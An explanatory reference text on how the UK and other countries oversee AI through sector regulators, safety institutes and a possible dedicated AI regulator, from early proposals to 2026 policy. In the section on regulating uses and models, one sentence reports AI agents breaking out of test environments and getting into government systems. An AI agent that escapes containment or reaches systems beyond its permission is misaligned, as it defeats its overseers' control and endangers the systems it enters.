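# Sector regulators, AI safety institutes and the question of a new AI regulator

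## Who can oversee what: regulators, safety institutes and AI models

Governments already have regulators, which are public bodies with legal powers over some part of economic or social life. A sector regulator covers one field, such as medicines, banking or broadcasting. A cross-sector regulator covers one kind of problem in every field, such as the misuse of personal data or mergers that weaken competition. Organisations in all of these fields now use artificial intelligence (AI), and governments disagree over whether existing regulators can oversee it between them or whether it needs its own regulator.

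Since 2023, several governments have also set up safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models and study their risks, usually without enforcement powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides the UK with similar bodies. Much of the debate is about how far an institute's knowledge can make up for what regulators lack, and what neither can do.

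### Powers and their limits

Regulators work with a handful of legal powers, and few hold the full set. British bodies supply examples of each:

- Making rules, or codes that spell out what a broad statute means in practice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.
- Demanding information. A 2025 Act gives the ICO new powers to require technical reports from companies and to compel witnesses.
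- Approving a product before anyone may sell it, as medicines regulators do with drugs.
- Fining. In November 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site for failing to check its visitors' ages, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, a law firm's survey of the regulators.
- Stopping an activity. In 2022 the ICO ordered Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web, to stop collecting UK residents' data. The company was still fighting the case in the courts at the end of 2025.

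Each power comes with a legal condition, which often limits what a regulator can do more than the power itself does. The UK's competition regulator has opened five merger investigations into AI partnerships since December 2023, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. According to Bird & Bird, it concluded in four of the five that it had no jurisdiction to investigate the deal in depth.

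Approval in advance is the rarest of the five. In February 2026 members of the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked officials from Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) whether any of them could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said they could not. William Malcolm of the ICO said that organisations must consult his office before some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the office has no veto.

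A safety institute has none of the five powers. The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside a government department. It tests leading models before and after their release, briefs policymakers and funds outside research, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its researchers study questions such as how much a model can help with a cyberattack and how well a developer's safeguards prevent misuse. Australia's AI Safety Institute has a similar job but puts more stress on helping domestic regulators. One of its three goals is to support them in responding to AI harms, while the rules come from existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety and discrimination. Both institutes provide test results and risk analysis and leave the decisions to others.

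The UK institute cannot require developers to give it pre-release access, the chance to test a model before the public can use it, and relies on voluntary agreements instead. In September 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A month later a minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. UK law would not have let the government compel access in either case.

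### Regulating uses and regulating models

Oversight can apply to both the use of AI systems and the development of the models behind them. Use regulation sets rules for what an AI system may do and how, and applies to the organisation that deploys or sells the system. Model regulation sets rules for how a developer builds, tests and releases a general-purpose AI model, which is trained once and then used by others for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

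Existing regulators mostly oversee particular uses of AI. Andrew Breeze, a director at Ofcom, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's powers over AI are "at the deployment and use-case level". This approach suits a regulator whose statute is about broadcasting or online safety, because the purpose for which AI is used shows which statute applies, but it suits general-purpose models badly. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, explains that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a specific task. A developer can sell access to such a model without claiming that it is suitable for diagnosis or lending.

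Some dangers also arise during testing, when an AI system has no customer or sector and there is no use to regulate yet. The same committee points to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

Model regulation has the opposite weakness. However thoroughly a developer or an institute tests a model, the tests won't settle whether a product that runs on it works in a particular hospital. In September 2026, a commission on AI in healthcare set up by the UK's medicines regulator found that AI products can perform differently in different settings and depend on the data, workflows and people around them, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The two kinds of regulation cover different risks, so a country could reasonably want both.

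Data protection law applies wherever anyone processes personal data, and developers train models on a great deal of it. The ICO therefore has legal authority over developers as well as the firms that use their models. It told Reuters in August 2026 that it regularly engages with OpenAI and Anthropic as their supervisor, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Its authority covers what developers do with people's data, but mostly not whether a finished model can break into a bank's systems.

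### One hospital, one triage assistant

Suppose an English hospital buys an AI assistant that ranks arriving patients by urgency, based on what they say about their symptoms. The vendor, a small software company, built it on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI developer. Patients deal only with the hospital, which never deals with the developer.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the medical claim. According to its *Call for Evidence* (2025), software with a medical purpose that fits the legal definition counts as a medical device, and software that ranks patients by urgency very probably does. The vendor must work out the device's risk class. For a low-risk device, the vendor itself declares that the device meets the requirements. For a medium-risk or high-risk device, an independent Approved Body examines the clinical evidence, risk management,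 quality system and instructions for use. The vendor then registers the device with the MHRA and may sell it in Great Britain (Northern Ireland follows EU rules). After that, the vendor must monitor the device, report and investigate serious incidents, and fix faults.

Whether the device rules apply depends on the purpose the vendor states. If the same company sold the same model only to transcribe consultations and draft letters, the rules would not apply, according to HTN's account of recent MHRA guidance. The risk class matters nearly as much. The healthcare commission found that many AI products are on the market in the lowest class on their makers' own declaration, with no outside check required. It recommended staged authorisation, with new models first working under close supervision, followed by continuous monitoring. The MHRA has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations,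 but the law has not yet changed, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

The ICO oversees the use of patient data and can investigate either the hospital or the vendor. They should agree in writing on who does what with the records and assess the risks to patients' privacy before they start.

Oversight of the hospital's conduct is split among more bodies. The Care Quality Commission inspects health services in England, and professional bodies such as the General Medical Council oversee the doctors who act on the rankings. If the assistant ranked patients from some ethnic groups lower than others with the same symptoms, the EHRC could also become involved, since the Equality Act covers anyone who provides a service. The MHRA lists the overlap between device rules, professional oversight and care regulation as a problem that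 needs managing.

If the developer replaces the underlying model with a newer version, the assistant may begin to rank some patients with chest pain too low. If a nurse notices, the hospital can switch the assistant off. The vendor must find and correct the cause, and report the incident to the MHRA if it is serious. The MHRA can enforce those duties. But the cause lies with the developer, who made no medical claim and so is not the maker of a medical device. Any duty the developer has to the vendor comes from their contract. No British regulator can check the new version for this kind of fault before its release, block the release, or require the developer to fix the fault. The UK institute may well have tested the model, though more likely for its usefulness to hackers than for its judgment about chest pain, and it could only pass on its findings.

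The gap seems tolerable for a fault like this one, because the vendor is answerable, can change supplier, and has good reason to choose a reliable model. It is less tolerable if the same fault appears in a benefits office and an insurance firm that rent the same model, because separate regulators will then treat it as separate cases. None of the protections in the triage example apply when the danger is in the model itself and doesn't depend on a vendor, as with a model that can carry out a cyberattack.

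In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights reached much the same conclusion in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It said that UK law applies to AI mainly when it is deployed, which puts the burden on users rather than designers, and that regulators cannot test systems before release or block their release. Breeze had sounded more relaxed in February. When asked for something that no regulator covers, he could not immediately think of an example, though he mentioned chatbots and image generators at the "fuzzy, grey edge" of Ofcom's remit. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the regulators together cover most uses of AI and the committee was complaining about what happens before use.

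### Four designs

There are four main ways to arrange these bodies, and they differ in who holds the developer to account. Two involve a new regulator, either a frontier regulator that would regulate only frontier AI developers or a dedicated AI regulator whose main legal task would be regulating AI in every field.

| Design | Who makes the rules | Who tests | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators alone | Sector and cross-sector regulators, each within its remit | Product makers and their assessors; no public body routinely tests the underlying models | The same regulators, mainly against those who sell or deploy AI |
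| Existing regulators plus a safety institute | The same regulators | As above for products; the institute tests frontier models, usually with the developers' consent | The same regulators; the institute only advises |
| Existing regulators, a safety institute and a frontier regulator | Existing regulators for uses; the frontier regulator for frontier developers | As above for products; the institute tests models, with access that the frontier regulator can compel | Existing regulators against sellers and deployers; the frontier regulator against developers |
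| A dedicated AI regulator | One new body, for AI in every field | The new body, or testers it appoints | The new body, with sector regulators keeping their other powers |

The table separates these arrangements more sharply than real countries do, but it shows what each step adds. An institute adds knowledge of the models but no authority over them. A frontier regulator adds that authority but leaves the triage assistant with the MHRA. A dedicated regulator would also take over oversight of the triage assistant, or at least the part that concerns AI.

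The UK and Australia each have existing regulators plus an AI safety institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argued in July 2026 that this arrangement leaves the UK's safety institute without a link to regulatory action. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator for AI developers that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further, calling for a single statutory body that could set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing across all AI.

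Much of the disagreement over a single AI regulator is about what to compare AI with. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of that committee, compared it with pharmaceuticals, a big industry that does enormous good but can do great damage, and that no developed country would leave without its own regulator. Breeze asked whether AI might be closer to electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments leave to the sectors where it has the most effect. Stephenson doubted that AI is one thing, since the word covers both live facial recognition and ChatGPT, and wanted the government to fund the existing regulators properly first.

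The analogy with medicines fits AI products better than general-purpose models. A medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, using evidence from trials in patients who have them. The triage assistant fits that pattern well, which is why device rules can deal with it. A general-purpose model is not built for a particular set of uses, so an approving body would have to decide which of its thousands of possible uses to test. Supporters of a frontier regulator can reply that it would need to test only the few that could do severe damage.

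Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, argue that a single AI regulator for every sector could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how AI works in each, and could end up imposing the same rules on hospitals and law firms. But the UK already has at least 13 regulators with some remit over AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Having several bodies oversee the same technology creates a coherence problem, meaning gaps, overlaps or contradictions between them. The usual remedy is an interface agreement, a written arrangement that sets out what two bodies share, when they share it, and who acts on it.

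Three questions separate the four designs in practice: who has the expertise, who has the power, and who answers for the result.

Expertise and funding vary between regulators, even within one country. Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The EHRC, which would have to judge whether the triage assistant discriminates, has had an annual budget of £17.1 million since 2012, roughly a quarter of what the UK institute receives. An institute can share its knowledge with a poorer regulator if the two have a working channel for doing so and the regulator has someone who can interpret the results.

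Power is the easiest of the three to assess because statutes set it out. An overseer has power if it can force a developer to do something, such as hand over a model or delay a release.

It is harder to say who is responsible. Regulators make decisions that companies can challenge in court and that Parliament can question, as the Clearview AI case and the February hearing show. An institute gives advice, and ministers decide what to do about it and defend their decision. The UK institute, for example, wrote directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. Even in healthcare, which has the most oversight, it is not settled who answers to the patient whom the assistant ranked too low. The healthcare commission had to ask the government to make sure that patients can obtain redress when care that involves AI falls short.

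## The first arguments over a dedicated AI regulator, 2014 to 2022

The argument over an AI regulator is older than the general-purpose models that now dominate it. It began among American lawyers thinking about driverless cars, drones and trading software. Two British committees later rejected a dedicated regulator for the UK. Both sides still use most of the reasons they gave then.

### Three proposals for a new body

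Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, began his 2014 Brookings paper, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, with a suspected fault in Toyota cars. Customers said their cars had accelerated unexpectedly, causing deaths and injuries. The US road safety regulator found one mechanical cause, accelerator pedals that could catch on floor mats, but some experts suspected the software. The regulator lacked the expertise to check the software, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared it in February 2011. Calo worried that NASA could examine an occasional Toyota but not every new machine that ran on complex code.

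He collected other cases in which officials had struggled with the technology. Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011 but defined them so loosely that the law covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, so the state had to repeal it and write a new definition. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft, tried to stay out of the dispute over drones and privacy because its expertise was in safety. Some critics thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, had approved surgical robots too quickly because it treated robotic surgery like keyhole surgery.

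Calo proposed a small commission of engineers and lawyers that would advise other agencies, legislators and courts, and fund basic research. It would make no rules, at least at first, and he thought a general enforcement regime so early would be "highly undesirable". He wanted "a repository of expertise" that would help other bodies avoid mistakes, which is close to what safety institutes now do. But he also hoped it would grow into an agency that could one day regulate. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* replied that his intentions were good but the record of past bureaucracies counted against them. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) pointed out that he had not mentioned existing coordination, such as the National Robotics Initiative.

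Matthew Scherer, another American lawyer, wanted a body with more influence over products. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), he proposed that developers test their systems in a closed environment, then give a new agency the source code and the results. Agency staff would run their own tests and could certify a system as safe, perhaps only for certain settings. Certification would be voluntary, but it would reduce liability. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If the system was uncertified, every company in the chain of development and sale would be liable without proof of fault, and the victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. Scherer did not propose a power to ban systems because he feared that it would stifle innovation, but he accepted that an approval process like the one for drugs might be necessary if AI posed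 a catastrophic risk.

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed an agency that would set standards and require disclosure for most algorithms that needed oversight. The most dangerous ones would need the agency's approval before sale, which it could refuse. It might, for example, require a driverless car to match the safety record per mile of a typical 2012 vehicle, and approve it only for highways. Andrew Tutt was then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

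Tutt relied heavily on the FDA's history. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects around the world, Congress tightened the rules on drug trials. Tutt concluded that governments should give a regulator such powers over algorithms before a disaster happens. The history supports acting early, but it doesn't show that the regulator has to be new. In both cases Congress strengthened an existing regulator that knew the field.

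### Two British committees decide against

The House of Lords committee on AI heard arguments for and against a new regulator for its 2018 report, *AI in the UK*. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, and ORBIT, a research centre on responsible technology, asked for one. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, which also campaigns on privacy, thought a new regulator might overlap with many others and preferred to make existing regulators "AI informed". Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey predicted that if the law covered only "AI" software, some companies would stop calling their products AI. Few witnesses said clearly what specific rules they wanted.

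The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that sector regulators were best placed to judge what their fields needed. It added that the government's new Office for AI should look for gaps in existing law, and that the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, should advise on whether regulators had enough money, because the extra burden on them might be substantial.

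Two years later the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, studied AI in public services. It also opposed a "new, shiny" regulator, as quoted in Global Legal Post's *UK government advisory body rules out setting up an AI regulator*. In *Lord Evans letter to regulators on AI*, the committee's chair repeated that the weight of evidence was against a specific AI regulator because it "would inevitably overlap with existing regulators".

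The committee did think that regulators would need help, and proposed a "regulatory assurance body" that would advise them on AI and, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*, look for gaps between them. It wanted the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to do the job. The centre never made that its main work, though it still gave regulators some support. By the time of the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2024 update, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, the government described the centre's primary role as developing tools for responsible adoption of AI, and had renamed it to match. The government followed the committee's advice against a new regulator more fully, leaving AI with existing regulators in its 2023 white paper.

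### How well the arguments hold up

A new AI regulator would have to learn fields that existing regulators already know. The healthcare commission's 2026 findings are good evidence that this knowledge matters. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017) argued that the FDA should make developers disclose information about their algorithms so that hospitals and insurers could evaluate them too, which implies that even a medicines regulator is too far from patients to judge them alone.

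But the road safety regulator knew cars and not software, and the aviation regulator knew flight safety and not privacy. Tutt added that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft under two sets of rules, and that what one agency learned about it would not readily reach the other. He is right about the second point, but two sets of rules seem less of a problem, since a car and an aircraft can fail in different ways and endanger different people.

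Both sides also cited speed in their arguments. The law firm Kemp Little told the Lords that detailed legislation can be almost out of date by the time it passes, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, advised waiting to see whether there were any genuine gaps, according to the Law Gazette. Scherer accepted that much of this applied to his own proposal. Before a US federal agency can change a rule, it must analyse the effects, get White House clearance and take public comments. By then, the product may have caused harm or become obsolete. A legislature also usually fixes an agency's structure in the law that creates it, so the agency loses much of its flexibility from the start.

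Tutt replied that technology moves so quickly that "too soon" to regulate can become "too late" with hardly any time in between. Existing agencies can also be slow. Calo noted that the US communications regulator had spent ten years considering radios that choose their own frequency. The Lords committee's advice to wait "at this stage" was reasonable in 2018, when it was mostly hearing about personal data and particular uses of AI. But a new regulator takes years to legislate for and staff, so if a government waits for proof of a gap in regulation, the gap will remain for those years too.

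The usual objection to a single powerful agency is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Tutt conceded the risk but thought incoherence and inaction were more likely if power stayed scattered. He cited work on both sides. Rachel Barkow, a law professor, had argued that two agencies are harder to capture than one. Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who proposed the US consumer finance regulator, had argued that consumer groups find it hard to oppose banks in many state legislatures at once and may do better at a single federal body.

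Capture is more likely than usual in AI because a regulator of frontier developers would deal with only a few very large companies and recruit many of its specialists from them. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft called for a new agency, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*; Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted it to license work above a certain scale of capabilities. Their support doesn't prove bad faith, but a licence costs a large company less, relative to its size, than a small one. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warned of "check-box certification", which could distract from the enforcement powers that governments already have. Sector regulators can be captured too; Scherer observed that money buys influence with legislatures, agencies and courts alike. The risk of capture therefore seems a reason to design an agency carefully more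 than a reason to prefer many regulators to one.

Accountability has a similar problem. Scherer thought elected legislators should set the goals of AI regulation, because deciding how much risk the public should bear is a value judgement. Independent experts would assess particular systems, and courts would decide who paid for harm. He recognised that independence "comes at the price of alienation" from the public. A single regulator would at least give Parliament one body to question, but it could divide responsibility for a product. The MHRA is now responsible for the whole triage assistant as a medical device. If an AI regulator were responsible for the model inside it, each regulator could blame the part the other oversaw.

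Tutt admired how Congress had concentrated power in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under one director. That design also makes an agency easier to disable than several regulators with separate statutes. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will, and in February 2025 an acting director ordered staff to stop nearly all work.

### When several agencies share a field

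The British objection that a new regulator would overlap with others is true, but it applies to the existing regulators too. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, two American law professors, gave an influential account of this problem in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). Legislatures often give several agencies overlapping or interlocking powers, sometimes deliberately. Merging the agencies is politically difficult and can destroy specialised knowledge, so Freeman and Rossi concentrated on ways to make them work together:

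- Consultation, where one agency must or may ask another's view before it decides.
- Interface agreements, which in the United States are mostly memoranda of understanding.
- Joint rules. In 2010 the US environmental and road safety agencies issued coordinated standards for car emissions and fuel economy, because manufacturers had to meet both.
- Central supervision, which in the United States means the White House.

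Consultation slows decisions, and courts generally cannot enforce a memorandum, so an agency can neglect it when priorities change. Central supervision makes agencies more consistent but brings them closer to politicians.

Tutt cited Freeman and Rossi to show that agencies often share a field and work together, and argued that an AI agency could add expertise even if others kept primary responsibility for cars or drugs. This answers the committee's objection reasonably well. A central body might even reduce the number of agreements needed between regulators. The UK has at least 13 regulators with an AI remit. If 13 regulators each made an agreement with every other, they would need 78 agreements, whereas a central body would need only 13, one with each regulator. Many pairs have little to discuss, so 78 is an upper limit.

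Regulators can resolve overlaps and contradictions by coordinating, but a memorandum between them can't create legal powers that neither has, such as authority over a model developer. Partly for this reason, Tutt wanted his proposed agency to have ultimate authority over algorithms. That is harder to reconcile with leaving other agencies in the lead, and he did not fully explain how to do so.

Some lawyers doubted both designs. According to an article abstract reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2020), sectoral approaches "hit their limits" with AI, and a new agency such as Tutt's or Calo's would also be of limited use. The abstract attributed these limits to AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability, and to the incentives of the people and institutions that develop it.

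### Pooling expertise

Calo, Scherer and Tutt all worried about a shortage of people in government who understand the technology. Tutt thought one agency could attract top talent more easily than ten, but Scherer was less sure that any agency could. In a young field, the only people able to assess the risks may be the researchers building the systems, and companies pay them more than governments do. The leading methods also change, so experts on one generation of AI may struggle to judge the next.

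Evidence from British regulators confirms the shortage. The Committee on Standards in Public Life wrote to 49 regulators in July 2023 and got 25 replies. Almost all of the respondents were adapting their practices to AI, but some said limited money was slowing them down. The Office of Rail and Road had changed nothing, partly because it lacked in-house skills and contacts elsewhere in government. The regulators that didn't reply may have been worse prepared, but the survey can't show whether they were.

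The Toyota case showed that a regulator can use someone else's expertise, so a government can pool testing capacity without pooling legal powers. A simple calculation, with figures invented for this reference, shows when doing so saves money.

Suppose that *n* regulators each pay *F* for enough staff and computing power to test AI models. Together they pay *nF*. If one institute does the testing instead, it pays *F* once, and each regulator pays a translation cost *t* to turn the institute's general findings into something it can use. For the MHRA, that might mean a specialist who can work out what a test of a model implies for a triage assistant, and some further trials in hospitals. The total is *F* + *nt*, so pooling is cheaper when

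*F* + *nt* < *nF*, which means *t* < *F*(1 − 1/*n*).

With 19 regulators and *F* = 10, separate capacity costs 190. Pooling costs less if *t* is below about 9.5, and it costs 48 if *t* is 2. As the number of regulators grows, the limit on *t* approaches *F*, so pooling saves money unless translation costs nearly as much as doing all the testing.

The apparent strength of this case for an institute depends on the assumption that every regulator would otherwise buy the full capacity, which most would not. If each needed only a fifth as much, because it tested only the products in its own field, separate provision would cost 38. Pooling would then be cheaper only if *t* were below about 1.5. The saving is therefore largest for work that every regulator would have to repeat, such as testing the safeguards of a general-purpose model, and smallest for work specific to one field.

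The sum also assumes that a test is equally useful to every regulator. An institute that spends its time on cyberattacks may have no useful results for a regulator worried about chest pain, even if it can share them cheaply. Someone must decide which regulator's question comes first, and a small regulator may wait a long time. A mistake by the only institute could mislead 19 regulators at once, while separate teams might have caught it. The sum also assumes that testers can get access to the model and that regulators have the power to act on the results. Calo's commission would have faced the same limits, because it would have relied on other agencies to act on its advice.

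### Separating assessment from decisions

If one body tests and another decides, the two need a clear division of work. Regulators of chemicals and food have tried for decades to separate these tasks. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors of a chemical ask whether it can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much people are exposed to. They then describe the overall risk and its uncertainty. Managers decide what to do about the risk, and also consider cost, technical feasibility and public opinion. The distinction is meant to stop officials from adjusting the science to fit a decision they have already made.

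The committee did not want a separate body to do the assessments. It thought that agencies should keep the two tasks distinct but within the same agency, because assessors who work far from the decision-makers may answer the wrong question. It recommended published assessments and independent review instead.

The European Union went further after the BSE ("mad cow") crisis and set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002. A company that wants to sell a new food additive sends its data to the European Commission, which asks EFSA for an opinion. EFSA's scientists assess the additive's safety but cannot approve or ban it. The Commission drafts the decision, representatives of the member states vote on it, and both may consider factors other than safety. EFSA is the closest existing model for an evidence supplier in AI.

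Critics of this division object that nobody can assess a risk without making value choices. The 1983 committee acknowledged the problem. When data are missing, scientists must choose between plausible assumptions, for example about how to predict the effect of a small dose on people from the effect of a large dose on rats. The choice depends partly on whether it would be worse to ban something harmless or to leave something harmful on sale.

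In 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider the white food colouring titanium dioxide safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it from food the following year. British scientific advisers disagreed with EFSA's conclusion, and the colouring stayed legal in Great Britain. The advisers and EFSA differed mainly over how much doubt should count against an additive, a question science alone doesn't settle.

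The staff of an AI safety institute must make the same kind of choices when they decide which dangers to test for, how long to try to defeat a model's safeguards before calling them strong, and what success rate at a harmful task to treat as alarming. Margot Kaminski, a law professor, raised a more basic objection in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, arguing that treating AI's harms as risks is itself a value choice. Risk regulation brings what she called "policy baggage", problems already known from other fields. It may easily overlook harms that are hard to measure, such as an insult to someone's dignity, even if every test is sound.

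These objections justify distrusting an institute that presents its findings as pure science, but they are a weaker reason to stop separating testing from regulation. A regulator that did its own testing would make the same choices, and outsiders would be less likely to notice them. The 1983 committee proposed writing down in advance which assumptions assessors should use when data are lacking. An institute could do the same, and its minister could approve the assumptions that depend most on values.

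EFSA has an advantage over an institute without legal powers because nobody may sell a new food additive in the EU until the Commission has authorised it, so the applicant has to supply data and the Commission has to make a decision. An AI developer can release a model in the UK without asking permission, so a worrying test result may reach a regulator that has no decision to make. Once institutes existed, people disputed whether they should have the power to authorise models themselves. Scherer had raised the underlying problem in 2016, when he wrote that a government that only researched AI safety and published its findings would still need some way to encourage or require developers to use them.

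## The UK keeps AI with its existing regulators, 2022 to early 2026

In March 2023, the British government turned the two committees' advice into policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A white paper sets out what a government intends to do, often before a bill, but this one came without a bill. Ministers rejected a new AI regulator because they thought it would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with regulators that already knew their fields.

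Businesses had told DSIT that they could not work out which rules applied to them. DSIT gave the example of a fictional insurer that wants an algorithm to set its premiums. Data protection, equality and consumer law all apply, as do the rules for financial firms, and the company delays its product because it can't tell how they fit together. A 2022 policy paper had proposed a small coordinating unit, but many respondents wanted central government to do more. The white paper therefore combined a set of principles for regulators with a team in government to keep the regulators consistent.

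### Principles without legal force

DSIT wanted to regulate how organisations use AI rather than the technology itself. It thought a chatbot that sorts customers' questions for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps diagnose patients.

DSIT also declined to write a legal definition of AI and instead described two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity meant that AI systems learn patterns that people may not easily see in the data, and autonomy meant that some systems make decisions without a person's continuing control. Regulators could turn these traits into definitions for their own fields. Jerry Fishenden had warned the Lords in 2018 that companies might stop calling their products AI to escape a law about AI. Under this design they would gain nothing by doing so, because no legal duty depended on the label.

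DSIT asked regulators to apply five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness. AI systems should work reliably, and organisations should keep checking for risks throughout a system's life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability. People should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions as far as the risk demands.
- Fairness. AI should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
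- Accountability and governance. It should be clear who is responsible for a system at each stage, from development to use.
- Contestability and redress. People should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

Each regulator would decide which principles mattered in its field and apply them with the powers it already had. It would publish guidance on how to comply, jointly with other regulators if a product fell under several of them. If it found a risk that its powers did not cover, it would report it to ministers, who could change its remit or the law.

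The principles put no duty on any company. A company that ignores them breaks the law only if it also breaks a statute, such as the Equality Act. For the triage assistant, the MHRA could read the safety principle into its device rules and the ICO could ask for more openness with patients, but the MHRA's powers would still apply only to the vendor. DSIT also used an AI triage system as an example and said that liability for bad advice was unclear. It thought it was too soon to decide who in the supply chain should be liable.

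Ministers planned one legal change, which they expected to make after a trial period. It would require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had considered them, but could conclude that its field needed no action. Ministers would drop the duty if it proved unnecessary.

Some regulators had already told DSIT that they lacked a statutory basis for applying the principles. The duty would have only partly addressed that complaint, because it would have pushed regulators with suitable powers to consider using them on AI but given no new powers to regulators without them.

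DSIT waited because it thought rigid requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder for government to respond to new developments. Industry strongly agreed. This view was reasonable in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, when nobody knew which uses would matter most. But waiting meant the design depended on regulators having the will and the money to apply principles that nobody could enforce, and on a central team noticing when they failed to apply them.

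### The central team

DSIT gave this central work to government itself, at least at first, and said that an independent body might do it better in the longer term. The main tasks were:

- Keeping a register of AI risks across the whole economy, including unlikely but catastrophic ones, and finding a regulator for any risk that had none.
- Checking whether the framework worked and advising ministers on changes.
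- Spotting conflicts in how regulators read the principles, and helping to resolve them.
- Watching for new developments, and helping companies whose products fell under several regulators.

Self-driving cars show how the team was meant to deal with a gap. British law keeps roads safe largely by licensing human drivers, so no regulator could approve a car that drives itself. The government identified the problem, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. But transport has its own department, and manufacturers wanted clear rules. There is no similar push for a law when a gap falls between departments or benefits the companies involved.

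The central team could not instruct regulators, and DSIT promised not to undermine their independence. Freeman and Rossi had listed central supervision as one way to coordinate agencies, but in their American example the White House had authority over the agencies it supervised. DSIT's team relied on persuasion and on ministers staying interested.

DSIT had promised to respond to its consultation and issue guidance to regulators within six months, but it took more than ten months, doing both in February 2024. Its later plans included a draft risk register for consultation and a first report on how well regulators were applying the principles. A general election in July 2024 brought in a different government.

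In November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced a private member's bill to put the principles into statute and create an AI Authority, which would look for gaps and keep regulators' approaches aligned. The authority would have coordinated the existing regulators without replacing them, much as Tutt had suggested an agency could in the United States. The government did not support the bill.

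### Thirteen strategies in 2024

The consultation drew 409 written responses. The government's reply, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), reports that most of those who answered the relevant questions supported the duty on regulators, and most thought people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to seek redress. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI plans offer ‘inadequate’ human rights protection, says EHRC*, the EHRC broadly supported the approach but thought it did too little for human rights and equality. DSIT replied that it did not need to add human rights to the principles because the law already required regulators to respect those rights.

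DSIT put off the duty again, saying that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability". Instead, it asked regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April 2024, including the risks in their fields, the skills they had and needed, and their plans for the next year. It also announced a steering committee of officials and regulators, a review of gaps in regulators' powers, and £10 million to build regulators' AI skills.

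Thirteen regulators, from the Bank of England to the exams regulator Ofqual, published AI strategies, according to the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024). techUK, which represents technology companies, thought the most comprehensive came from the ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which already worked together on digital matters. The ICO presented AI largely as business as usual because it believed data protection law already dealt with the risks. The strategy from Ofgem, the energy regulator, contained much less.

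techUK also picked out the MHRA, whose strategy, MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024), reported about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device. The agency expected to have 7.5 within a year. Even the larger number seems small for a regulator that has to follow every triage assistant, scan reader and symptom checker on the British market.

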